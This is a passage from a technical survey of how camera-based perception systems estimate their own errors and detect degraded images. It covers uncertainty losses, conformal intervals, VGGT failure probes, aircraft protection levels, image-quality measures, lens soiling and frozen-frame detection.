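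The degradations are synthetic, and the method's performance on a new kind of degradation is hard to predict. When Becker and colleagues trained the method without Gaussian noise, the error of the precision-recall curve on noisy images was 0.085, below the baseline's 0.229. When they left out glass blur, the error was 0.161, above the baseline's 0.099. Even with all 17 degradations in training, the method's curves were worse than the baseline's in four of the 18 conditions.

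The researchers also trained and tested versions on real driving images from BDD100K, grouped by road type and by day or night. For vehicles, the curve error fell from 0.068 to 0.031, but a monitor that used only image brightness reached 0.037. For people, the error fell from 0.059 to 0.036, compared with 0.041 for the brightness monitor. On city streets at night, DOBI's curves for people were worse than the baseline's. Choosing thresholds from the predictions raised F1 by only about 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people.

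A simpler method, which classifies the degradation and returns the stored curves for that class, did better than DOBI on the original 18 conditions, with an average error of 0.025 against 0.044. Its classifier was right on only 76% of images, but it tended to confuse conditions with similar curves, so the mistakes added little error. On pairs of degradations that had never been combined in training, a finer version of DOBI with 32 points per curve did better than a lookup that blends the stored curves, with an average error of 0.081 against 0.087.

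Most of the evidence comes from one small detector and one class of object. Each new detector needs its own measurements and monitor. In tests with two larger person detectors, the error of the precision-recall curves was 60% and 69% lower than the baseline. For one of them, YOLO11-m, the monitor set the threshold to zero on more than 99% of the pixelated images, which led to about 1.8 false alarms per image.

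## Precision as the expected error of a position or distance

A detector can find every pedestrian but report their positions inaccurately. Braking a car in time or lining up an aircraft with a runway requires knowing how far off a reported position may be. Positional precision measures this as the inverse of the expected error's variance. If a network predicts the left edge of a box with a standard deviation σ of 2 pixels, the variance is 4 and the precision is 1/4. Engineers usually quote σ because it has the same unit as the position.

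### How a network learns to predict its own error

A network can output σ alongside the position, but nobody can label a training image with the right σ, because each image supplies only one true position and therefore one error. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe a loss that needs no such labels:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

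Here $y$ is the true position and $\mu$ the predicted one. The first term is the squared error relative to the predicted variance, so it shrinks when the predicted position is more accurate or, where the error is large, when σ is larger. The second term penalizes a large σ. Without it, the network could bring the loss close to zero by giving every prediction a very large σ.

Suppose the box edge with σ = 2 turns out to be 8 pixels off. It lies four standard deviations away, which would happen about once in 16,000 predictions if the errors followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The loss is therefore high:

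| Predicted σ (pixels) | Loss if the edge is 8 pixels off | Loss if the edge is 1 pixel off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In both columns, the loss is lowest when σ equals the actual error. The network can't predict individual errors, so it minimizes its average loss by matching σ² to the average squared error on similar images. If half the edges in blurred images are 2 pixels off and half are 6 pixels off, the best σ² is 20, which makes σ about 4.5 pixels.

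Dividing by σ² also reduces the influence of noisy images on training. In Kendall and Gal's tests on Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with laser-measured depths, a version of this loss reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, stayed at about 3.9 metres.

Developers can also add the error estimate to a finished network. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) froze a network that locates points such as knees or runway corners, then trained extra output layers to predict the size and direction of its errors. The predicted positions stay the same, which matters in aviation because changing them could mean repeating the certification work.

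### Noise in the image and ignorance in the model

An estimated position can be wrong because the image doesn't contain enough information. For example, a distant car covers only a few pixels, and a blank wall has no visible detail to judge its distance by. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not help. The estimate can also be wrong because the network never learned to handle that kind of scene. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could fix it.

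A single predicted σ mostly captures the noise in the image. The network learns σ from its errors on the training images, and a large network with plenty of data eliminates most of the avoidable ones. The remaining errors come mainly from ambiguous images, so the network learns to predict σ from visible signs of ambiguity, such as distance or a half-hidden edge. The loss does not determine what σ should be on an unfamiliar kind of image.

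Kendall and Gal measured the difference with depth networks trained on parts of Make3D. They estimated the model's own uncertainty from how much its depth predictions varied between dropout runs.

| Training images | Test images | Typical error (metres) | Average predicted variance | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
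| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | Indoor scenes | not reported | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More training data reduced the variance between runs but hardly affected the predicted variance. When the fully trained network was given indoor scenes, which were absent from its training data, the variance between runs rose by three quarters, while the predicted variance fell slightly.

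Image noise and model uncertainty were less clearly separated in segmentation. Moving from street scenes to indoor scenes increased the measure of image noise from 0.111 to 0.264 and the measure of model uncertainty about ninefold. On familiar images, the two measures ranked pixels almost equally well. Kendall and Gal suggest that when a network estimates only one of them, it partly compensates for the missing one.

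A monitor can add the variance between runs to the average variance that the runs predict. If three runs put a pedestrian at 18, 20 and 25 metres, each with a predicted σ of 1 metre, the variance between runs is 8.7 and the average predicted variance is 1. The total is 9.7, which gives a combined σ of 3.1 metres, about three times the σ predicted by any single run. But running one of Kendall and Gal's networks 50 times could take 50 times as long as running it once.

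### Checking the intervals

If errors are Gaussian, the true position should lie within 1.64σ of the prediction 90% of the time. A developer can test this by counting how often it does on labelled images, then repeating the count for other intervals, such as 50% and 95%. The average gap between the stated and actual percentages summarizes the result. Some papers call this average the expected calibration error (ECE), but it differs from the ECE of a classifier.

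*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) used the Gaussian loss to train networks that locate the four corners of a runway. On 1,261 validation images, the network it examined most closely had an average error of 0.8 pixels. That network was slightly overconfident, and its σ values needed to be about 20% larger to be calibrated. If the errors were otherwise Gaussian, its 90% intervals would have contained the true coordinate about 83% of the time.

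Stretching σ works only if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution. Klushyn and colleagues found that they often don't when a network locates people's joints. The network sometimes confuses the left leg with the right, which puts a knee much farther from its true position than would be expected under a Gaussian. For one large network, rescaling σ to fit a Gaussian increased the average coverage gap from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points, probably because a few huge errors inflated the variance and made the intervals too wide for ordinary predictions. A Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme errors, reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

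Good coverage alone, like good calibration alone, doesn't make an estimate useful for warnings, since a network could reach 90% coverage by giving every distance the same interval of ±10 metres. Valentin and colleagues therefore also check that the intervals are narrow. Klushyn and colleagues sort predictions by their predicted variance and test whether actual errors grow with it.

### Widening intervals with conformal prediction

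Conformal prediction reaches a target coverage without assuming a bell curve or even a good network. Zouzou and colleagues applied it to runway boxes, because the next stage of their landing system looks for the runway's corners inside the box and needs the whole runway to be there. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled images kept out of training and match each predicted box to the true one.
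2. For each side, record how far the true box extends beyond the predicted box.
3. Sort these distances and choose a margin that covers the required share of them.
4. Move that side of every new box outwards by the margin.

A box encloses at least 90% of runways completely if each of its four sides falls short at most 2.5% of the time. With 199 calibration images, the margin for a side is the 195th smallest distance. A new image's distance is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible places in the sorted list, and it is within the margin in 195 of them, or 97.5%. The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's width or height.

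Widening a box can lower its IoU. Adding 10 pixels to every side of a perfectly placed box of 200 by 100 pixels reduces its IoU from 1 to 0.76. Zouzou and colleagues therefore count a detection as robust only if the box encloses the whole runway and its IoU is still above a limit.

The sorted-list argument assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have come is equally likely. Distribution shift violates this assumption. If the detector was calibrated in clear weather and fog makes its errors larger, the new distance will tend to fall near the top of the list. For a single position with Gaussian errors, doubling the errors reduces a 90% interval's coverage to 59%, and nothing in the output shows the drop.

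Even when the premise holds, the coverage target applies to the average over all images. If three quarters of a system's images are taken by day and the rest at night, it could reach 90% coverage overall with 99% by day and 63% at night. The guarantee for boxes also applies only to runways that the detector has found.

### VGGT: geometric confidence and failed camera positions

VGGT is a network that reconstructs a 3D scene from ordinary photographs. In one pass, it estimates each camera's pose (its position and direction) and the distance and 3D position of every pixel. It gives a confidence for each distance and each 3D point but not for the camera poses, so a robot that builds a map from these poses has no direct warning when one is badly wrong.

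*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested whether the point confidence could serve as that warning. It used HardMatch, a set of deliberately difficult image pairs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate. After filtering, the set had 903 pairs in 97 categories, typically with 11 hand-marked matching points per pair. If the two camera poses are right, the match for a point in the first image must lie on a particular line in the second. A pair counted as a failure if the marked points missed their lines by a median of more than 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width.

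The researchers calculated a confidence score for each image pair by averaging the point confidence over each image and taking the lower of the two averages. They compared this score with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features while the network stays fixed. The probe used features from the last layer that combines the two views. Every test pair came from a category absent from the probe's training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with π³, a second reconstruction network.

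| | VGGT | π³ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| AUROC, own confidence | 0.797 | 0.622 |
| AUROC, classifier trained on all outputs | 0.777 | 0.769 |
| AUROC, probe of internal features | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Failures in the most confident half | 12.2% | 27.3% |
| AUROC in that half, own confidence | 0.699 | 0.528 |
| AUROC in that half, probe | 0.900 | 0.927 |

VGGT's confidence does track failure across the whole benchmark. Within a group of pairs with similar confidence, however, it says little about which ones failed. (The two middle failure rates below follow from the published totals.)

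| Pairs, by VGGT's confidence | Failure rate | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident quarter | 64% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Second quarter | about 51% | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Third quarter | about 18% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Most confident quarter | 6% | 0.57 | 0.82 |

This second table is somewhat biased against confidence. Sorting pairs by a score and then looking within one quarter removes most of the variation in that score, so its AUROC would fall even if it were a good indicator. A fairer test uses each score to choose which half of the pairs to accept. Failures made up 12.4% of the half chosen using confidence and 3.8% of the half chosen using the probe. When both flagged about the same number of pairs, the probe caught 88% of the failures and confidence caught 68%.

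The way the confidence score was trained probably explains this. VGGT learned it with a loss that, like the Gaussian loss, gives less weight to points that are hard to place. The score therefore describes how uncertain each point is, and every point can look easy to place even when the two cameras are inconsistent with each other. The information needed to detect the inconsistency appears only where the network compares the views. Probes of the layers that process each image separately never exceeded an AUROC of 0.652. In the layers that combine the views, the AUROC stayed near that level at first, then rose from 0.69 to 0.93 within four layers. π³ showed a similar jump.

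The result held for failure limits from 10 to 100 pixels. Shuffling the labels reduced the probe's performance to chance, as expected if no information about the test pairs leaked into its training.

How well the probe transfers to other images depends on the kind of failure. Without retraining, it detected rotation errors above 15° in landmark photographs with an AUROC of 0.975, against 0.906 for confidence, though only 22 of the 1,262 pairs failed. On indoor scenes, almost all the large errors were in the direction of movement between two cameras, which the images barely determine when the cameras are close together. The probe's AUROC there was 0.442, worse than guessing, while confidence reached 0.636. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached 0.910, so the features contained information that the first probe had not learned to use.

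The probe also needs labelled failures for training, whereas the network outputs its confidence score without any extra training. Giving VGGT more photographs of the same scene removed most failures on the landmark pairs. With 4 to 16 views, the probe had no clear advantage over confidence on the few failures that remained. Discarding the image pairs that the probe flagged did not noticeably improve reconstructions from many photographs either, because fewer than 2% of those pairs had failed and the standard method already handled them.

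### Error bounds for aircraft

Aviation rules already require navigation equipment to report how large its position error may be. Satellite receivers do this, and engineers want the same from cameras that could replace them when the satellite signal is jammed.

*Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) presents a backup positioning system for aircraft on the ground. A network marks the centrelines, stop lines and pavement in the camera image. The system compares the result with what the camera should see from various positions on the airport map and combines this comparison with measured speed and heading. It outputs an estimated position and, for each confidence level, an error ellipse.

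On 60 simulated test journeys, the median error was 0.07 metres across the taxiway and 1.95 metres along it, where a plain centreline looks much the same from one metre to the next. After recalibration on separate data, the share of true positions inside the ellipse differed from the stated share by an average of 4.5 percentage points across all confidence levels. With a gap of that size, a 90% ellipse would contain the aircraft between about 85% and 95% of the time.

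A landing aircraft needs a much stricter bound, one that also allows for a wrongly identified runway corner. Valentin and colleagues check whether the four predicted corners fit the known shape of the runway. When they shifted the far end by 184 metres, the mismatch clearly exceeded the usual range. But the check can miss a smaller fault, or an error that moves all the corners together. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large an error could remain after a passed check:

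$$\text{bound} = g\lambda + k\sigma$$

The first part covers undetected faults. λ is the largest mismatch that could plausibly pass the check, and *g* is the most position error a fault can cause per unit of mismatch. The second part covers ordinary noise. With a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, split equally between noise and faults, *k* is about 4.6. If the bound exceeds the error the operation can tolerate, the system reports that it is unavailable.

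These bounds can be very wide. In a simulation with four corners, each with 1 pixel of noise, the bound on the distance to the runway exceeded 700 metres when the aircraft was 2 kilometres away. This was partly because, from straight ahead, moving closer changes the image in nearly the same way as tilting the nose. When other sensors supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bound fell below 140 metres. Using 30 points along the runway instead of four also reduced the bound at 1 kilometre, from over 400 metres to under 26 metres.

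Bruvik and colleagues have not yet measured how often the bound holds on real images. The bound assumes a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner, for which there is no operating record. It also depends on the noise level σ being correct, since doubling σ doubles the bound.

Klushyn and colleagues tested a network's predicted errors on landing images. In conditions like those used for training, the predicted error ranges contained the true positions of the runway corners in the image about as often as stated. The ranges for the aircraft's position in space were less accurate, partly because small pixel errors have large and uneven effects at long range. On a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, the network failed in several frames, and its predicted errors did not consistently grow in those frames. A navigation system that weights its sensors by their stated variance would then rely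 too much on the camera.

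## Image-quality measures and what each one detects

A monitor can measure the image directly instead of relying on the network's own estimates. This requires a definition of image quality, a term people use for three different things. Fidelity is how closely an image matches a clean original, appearance is how good it looks to people, and usefulness is how well a person or program can do a given task with it.

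Readers can miss more tumours in images that score higher on quality measures. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared ordinary CT scans with lower-radiation scans reconstructed by AI. Readers rated the AI images slightly higher (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), and the tumours in them had a higher signal-to-noise ratio. But readers found only 136 of 161 liver tumours in the AI images, against 159 in the ordinary ones. The radiation dose and the reconstruction method changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

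Fidelity measures can fail in the same way. Delfino and colleagues show a brain scan with an artificial lesion added. An AI reconstruction from about an eighth of the data matched the original more closely, pixel by pixel, than a conventional reconstruction from about a quarter of the data. But the AI image was missing the lesion, which was visible in the conventional one.

### Comparing an image with its clean original

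The oldest fidelity measure still in wide use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of two images:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how closely an image matches a reference copy. For ordinary 8-bit images, it is 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels, where 255 is the highest pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixels. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 gives an MSE of 25 and a PSNR of 34 decibels. Making every pixel brighter by 5 gives the same PSNR, although noise hides fine detail and a small shift in brightness hides almost nothing.

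The structural similarity index, or SSIM, separates the two cases. It compares small windows of the images by their means ($\mu$), their variances ($\sigma^2$) and how closely their patterns vary together ($\sigma_{xy}$):

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The SSIM constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. For a window with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, SSIM is 0.999 for the brightness shift and 0.91 for the noise.

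Neither measure can normally be used at runtime, because a camera on a moving car takes one image of each moment and there is no clean copy to compare it with. Developers can use both measures in the laboratory, where they start with clean images and add the damage themselves. A runtime monitor needs a no-reference quality measure, which requires only the captured image.

The one exception is a check that *CD2* (2019) proposes for cars, where software often processes the camera image before anyone or anything uses it. The check compares the image before and after processing. The paper's example of bad processing is a contrast enhancement that leaves pedestrians hard to see. The check can catch bad processing but not mud on the lens, which appears in both versions.

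### Simple measures of a single image

In the table, $I_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $N$ is the number of pixels.

| Measure | Calculation | Fault it detects | Harmless cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum I_i$ | image too dark or too bright | night, snow |
| Underexposure | share of pixels below 10 | lost detail in shadows | black objects |
| Overexposure | share of pixels above 245 | glare | a white lorry |
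| Contrast | $\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (I_i-\mu)^2}$ | fog, haze | a plain wall |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | $\mu/\sigma$ within a uniform area | sensor noise | texture in that area |
| Sharpness | variance of the Laplacian | blur | a scene with little detail |

The standard deviation of pixel brightness measures contrast when calculated over the whole image and noise when calculated within a uniform area. A wall with a brightness of 100 and noise of 5 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, but the calculation is valid only if the wall is plain. On brickwork, it would count the pattern of the bricks as noise.

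The Laplacian measures how much a pixel differs from its four neighbours:

$$L(x,y) = I(x{+}1,y) + I(x{-}1,y) + I(x,y{+}1) + I(x,y{-}1) - 4I(x,y)$$

The Laplacian is zero in flat areas and large at sharp edges, so blur lowers its variance, while noise raises it. For example, if each pixel in an image of a blank wall has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the noise variance is 25. The Laplacian at each pixel is a weighted sum, with a weight of −4 for the pixel and 1 for each of its four neighbours. Because the noise is independent, the variance of this sum is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights, or 25 × 20 = 500.

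For comparison, in a scene of vertical stripes with a perfectly sharp edge of 50 brightness levels every 20 pixels, the Laplacian is +50 or −50 in two columns out of 20 and zero elsewhere, so its variance is 250. By this measure, the noisy blank wall is twice as sharp as the stripes. The table also includes stripes with edges blurred into a ramp of five equal steps, and shows the effect of replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood before computing the Laplacian.

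| Image | Variance of the Laplacian | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall, no noise | 0 | 0 |
| Blank wall, noisy | 500 | 10 |
| Sharp stripes, no noise | 250 | 28 |
| Blurred stripes, no noise | 10 | 3 |
| Blurred stripes, noisy | 510 | 13 |

Averaging gives the sharp stripes the highest score again. The clean wall still scores zero, even in perfect focus, so a fixed sharpness threshold will raise alarms on plain scenes unless the monitor also checks whether the scene contains any detail.

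### Explicit rules for a farm machine

Safety certifiers often review software by reading its code, which tells them little about a neural network. Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz (2017), in *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, therefore proposed checking the camera of an agricultural machine with short rules that a reviewer can understand. Several use a histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness level:

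- *Filled levels:* the share of brightness levels that hold more than 100 pixels. Bad exposure squeezes the image into few levels.
- *Fullest level:* the share of all pixels that fall in the most common level. A variant subtracts the least common level and is meant to detect a covered lens.
- *Fine detail:* the share of the image's energy that remains after a filter removes everything coarse. Blur lowers it.
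- *Bright and dark patches:* the area of the largest connected patch above 245 or below 10, which may come from direct sun or a partly covered lens.
- *Movement:* the share of image areas that have moved by more than a set amount. A low share suggests a stuck image.

Each rule sorts images into good, warning and error, so that a machine could slow down before it has to stop. For sharpness, the best version of the rule based on the fullest level reported an error when that level held more than 51% of the pixels and a good image when it held no more than about 11%.

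On 406 images the researchers had graded by hand, this version reached a precision and recall of 0.99 for acceptable images. This result is weaker evidence than it appears because the scoring counted one-grade errors as correct. Exposure had only three grades, so nearly every rule got a perfect score for it. For sharpness, the filled-levels and fine-detail rules had a precision of 0.857 and a recall of 1, the same as accepting all 406 images would have achieved.

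A second test, with one threshold instead of two, also reversed the order. When it separated the two sharpest grades from the rest, the fine-detail rule did best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91. The fullest-level rule scored 0.63, below the 0.74 expected from guessing. Ingibergsson and colleagues say their data set is too small for definite conclusions, but each of their checks addresses a named hazard and fits in a line or two of code.

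### BRISQUE and NIQE: the statistics of natural photographs

Clean photographs of very different scenes have some statistics in common, and damage changes them. BRISQUE, from Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik's *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (2012), measures the change in five steps:

1. From each pixel, it subtracts the weighted average of the surrounding pixels ($\mu$) and divides by their standard deviation ($\sigma$) plus 1: $\hat{I} = (I-\mu)/(\sigma+1)$.
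2. It makes a histogram of the results. For clean photographs this is close to a bell curve, while blur, for example, gives it a sharper peak. BRISQUE fits a curve to the histogram and keeps two numbers, for its shape and its width.
3. It multiplies each normalized value by its neighbour's, in four directions. Neighbours in a clean photograph tend to be both brighter or both darker than their surroundings, so the products are more often positive. Fitting a curve to the products gives four numbers per direction, or 16.
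4. It shrinks the image to half size and repeats the first three steps, for a total of 36 numbers.
5. A regression model, trained on people's ratings of damaged photographs, converts the 36 numbers into one score.

The third step allows BRISQUE to detect the noise in the wall image that the Laplacian measured as sharpness. The wall's normalized values form a bell curve, but neighbouring values are almost unrelated, so their products are positive about as often as negative.

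NIQE uses the same 36 numbers but no human ratings. It computes them for many patches of clean photographs and records their averages ($\nu_1$) and how they vary together ($\Sigma_1$). It does the same for patches of the new image ($\nu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$) and reports the distance between the two:

$$D = \sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{T}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

A larger distance means a less natural image, but not always a worse one. For example, a sharp picture of a page of text can be far from the statistics of natural photographs.

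The first step, normalization, also makes BRISQUE and NIQE less sensitive to lost contrast. A pixel 10 levels above its surroundings, where the local standard deviation is 10, has a normalized value of 10/11, or 0.91. If haze halves all the differences, that value drops only to 5/6, or 0.83. The plain contrast measure would fall by half, so it is worth using alongside either one.

### ARNIQA and CLIP-IQA: learned measures

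ARNIQA replaces the 36 hand-designed numbers with features from a neural network. Its developers added known mixtures of blur, noise, compression and other damage to clean photographs. They trained the network to give different photographs similar features if they had the same damage and different features otherwise, so the features describe the damage more than the scene. A simple linear model, fitted to human ratings, turns the features into a score.

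CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It measures how well the image matches the phrases "Good photo." and "Bad photo." and applies a softmax to the two results. If the scaled similarities are 22 and 21, the score is 0.73. The basic version needs no quality ratings. Other pairs of phrases, such as "Bright photo." and "Dark photo.", can measure other properties.

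Ratings and captions both come from people, so a detector may not be able to use an image with a high score.

### Training quality measures on machine performance

Since 2025, several groups have replaced the human raters with vision models. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied 30 kinds of damage to 1,000 clean images. They gave both versions to 15 vision-language models and 15 specialized models, and scored each damaged image by how little the damage changed the models' outputs.

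In one example, people rated a heavily pixelated mountain landscape 1.4 out of 5, but the models segmented and described it almost as they had the original, which gave it a model-based score of 3.5. In another image, a slight change in colour saturation hardly bothered people, who rated it 4.2, but led models to mistake a spaceship for a jellyfish, which lowered the model-based score to 2.9. Lens blur affected the models strongly, but brightening rarely did.

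The models also agreed less with each other than people did. The average rank correlation was 0.76 between two people's scores and 0.62 between two models' scores (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A single quality score can therefore only roughly fit all models.

Li and colleagues trained existing no-reference measures on either human ratings or machine scores. The table shows the rank correlation between the measures' output and the machine scores.

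| Measure | Severe damage, human-trained | Severe damage, machine-trained | Mild damage, human-trained | Mild damage, machine-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARNIQA | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| HyperIQA | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Training on machine scores helped all three measures grade severe damage, but it made ARNIQA worse on mild damage, which is harder to grade and probably more common in use.

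Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, built a larger collection, with 2.5 million damaged images and 75 vision models. They measured consistency (whether a model's output stays the same as on the clean image) and accuracy (whether the output is correct). A model that mislabels the clean image and repeats the mistake on the damaged one is consistent even though it is wrong. The table shows how well various measures ranked images by a combination of consistency and accuracy.

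| Measure | Classification | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (needs the original) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| SSIM (needs the original) | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| HyperIQA, human-trained | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| MANIQA, human-trained | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, machine-trained | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| RA-MIQA, machine-trained | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The machine-trained measures had an advantage because they were trained on the same ten kinds of damage, in other images. But the gap is large, and individual images show one reason for it. One damaged image had an SSIM of only 0.315, yet the models' outputs on it were 98% consistent. Another had an SSIM of 0.811 but a machine score of 0.046, because the damage was concentrated on the object the models had to recognize. RA-MIQA, the method Wang and colleagues propose, has a component that locates damage, which helped most in classification.

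Even RA-MIQA has clear weaknesses. For object detection, its rank correlation was 0.89 on pixelated images but only 0.66 on foggy ones. It predicted consistency better than accuracy (0.85 against 0.74), though a monitor needs to predict accuracy. A version trained for classification reached only 0.54 when tested on detection, so a developer can't assume a score made for one task will work for another.

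Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ML-CLIPSim*, compared pairs of damaged images with nearly equal PSNR, so that the amount of damage could not explain the results. They ran several models on each pair, and each model counted as a vote for the image that changed its outputs less. PSNR had almost no correlation with the votes (0.03), which was almost inevitable because the pairs were matched on PSNR. The multi-scale version of SSIM reached 0.50, and ML-CLIPSim, which was trained on such votes, reached 0.79. ML-CLIPSim needs the clean original image, so it suits designing image compression for machines but not monitoring a camera.

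### The automotive standard

Carmakers also need a common way to judge a camera before they install it. The IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* working group set out to fix what it called considerable ambiguity in how the industry measured image quality, both for images shown to drivers and for computer vision. The resulting standard, IEEE (2025), specifies test methods for comparing cameras from different suppliers.

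Imatest, a test-equipment company that helped write the standard, lists seven groups of indicators in *IEEE 2020*: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response, flicker and contrast. Spatial frequency response is a more careful measure of sharpness, based on how much contrast remains as detail gets finer. According to Image Engineering's *ieee p2020 standard testing*, the new indicators include contrast transfer accuracy and a measure of how well a camera handles flickering light.

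Such measurements usually rely on test charts and controlled lighting, which a car on the road doesn't have. A camera that does well in all of them when new can still have mud on its lens a year later.

### Dirty lenses and dead pixels

Camera faults can start in the lens, the colour filter, the sensor or the chip that processes the signal. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) cover each of these stages in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* and provide software that simulates 41 camera faults. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) earlier simulated vehicle-camera failures in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* and fed the images to six object detectors.

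Dirt is a particular problem for the cameras around a car's body because no windscreen protects them. *WoodScape* (2019) distinguishes opaque soiling, typically mud and dust, from transparent soiling, typically water and ice, though water can also make parts of the image opaque. Mud removes the texture from an area of the image, whereas a water drop leaves a blurred version of the scene.

Averages over the whole image respond weakly to a drop or dirt on the lens. If a drop wipes out all the detail in 5% of an evenly detailed image, the variance of the Laplacian falls by about 5%, less than it might change from one street to the next. Soiling detectors therefore usually divide the image into tiles or label each pixel. Their training labels are imprecise because, as *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) points out, annotators can disagree about how severe the same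 dirt is.

Knowing where the dirt is also makes the warning more useful. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes a system that can spray the lens with warm water, lower the confidence of the vision system's outputs, or keep using the parts of the image that are still clean. False alarms can waste the spray water, which comes from a tank that someone has to refill.

*VALISENS* (2025) uses a single classifier, trained on camera images, to distinguish between bad weather, a lens blocked by dirt, ice or condensation, and a permanent defect of the image sensor. To get enough examples of rare faults, its developers caused some of them physically.

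A fixed camera allows a simpler method, because it can compare each frame with its own earlier ones. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, track the average brightness and the average difference between adjacent pixels, which measures texture. In their main tests, the monitor reported a covered lens when three conditions held:

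- Texture was below 45% of its average over recent clean frames.
- Brightness had changed by more than 20 levels but no more than 45.
- Brightness was between 60 and 120.

Suppose the clean frames have an average brightness of 110 and an average texture of 12. A cloth over the lens lowers these to 80 and 3, and the monitor raises an alarm. If someone switches off the lights and the brightness falls to 30, this rule doesn't raise an alarm. The monitor leaves frames that trigger an alarm out of the average, so a cloth left in place can't change it.

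The method raises few false alarms but misses many faults. It raised no false alarms in nine hours of ordinary video, although that is too short to rule out a rate of about one every three hours. On real recordings of covered cameras, it caught 67% of the cases that met its conditions and under 2% of the others. Loss of focus that leaves the brightness unchanged doesn't meet its second condition. The method also detected only 3 of 80 simulated camera movements.

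A dead pixel is too small to noticeably change any of these averages. One pixel stuck at 255 in a grey area of brightness 100 adds about 0.5 to the variance of the Laplacian in a one-megapixel image, negligible next to the values in the hundreds above. In a single frame, it could be mistaken for a distant lamp. Over many frames it is easy to find, because it keeps the same value in the same place while its neighbours change.

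### Why a frozen frame passes every single-image test

A camera or its software can get stuck and keep delivering the last good frame. Any measure computed from a single image gives the same result for each repeat, so a frame that passed the checks for brightness, contrast, sharpness and naturalness when it was new will keep passing them. The vision system's confidence will normally stay the same too. In a moving car, the detector can then keep reporting an empty road based on an image of a place the car has already left.

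Comparing frames with earlier ones can detect a stuck image only if the test flags too little change. Ma and colleagues' monitor flags too much change, so a stuck but clean image would not trigger it. Ingibergsson and colleagues' movement rule is meant to detect stuck images, but a parked machine facing a still field produces the same reading as a stuck camera. In their tests, the rule was also poor at identifying which images showed movement.

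Sensor noise provides a better test for a frozen image. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels, two frames of a motionless scene still differ by an average of 5.6 levels per pixel. Identical frames are therefore strong evidence of a freeze, even when the car is standing still. The test can fail if software removes the noise, if the image is completely black and has no measurable noise, or if the system recompresses the stuck frame each time, introducing small differences.

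A frame counter written into each image avoids these problems when the freeze happens at a stage after the counter is added, because the number stops increasing. If the sensor is stuck but the counter keeps running, the fault shows only in the pixels.

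## How well image quality predicts a vision system's errors

A monitor that raises an alarm when image quality drops relies on an inference from "this image is degraded" to "this output is wrong". The inference holds only if three things are true:

- The quality measure detects the degradation.
- Degradation of that kind harms this particular network.
- The harm falls on this particular image.

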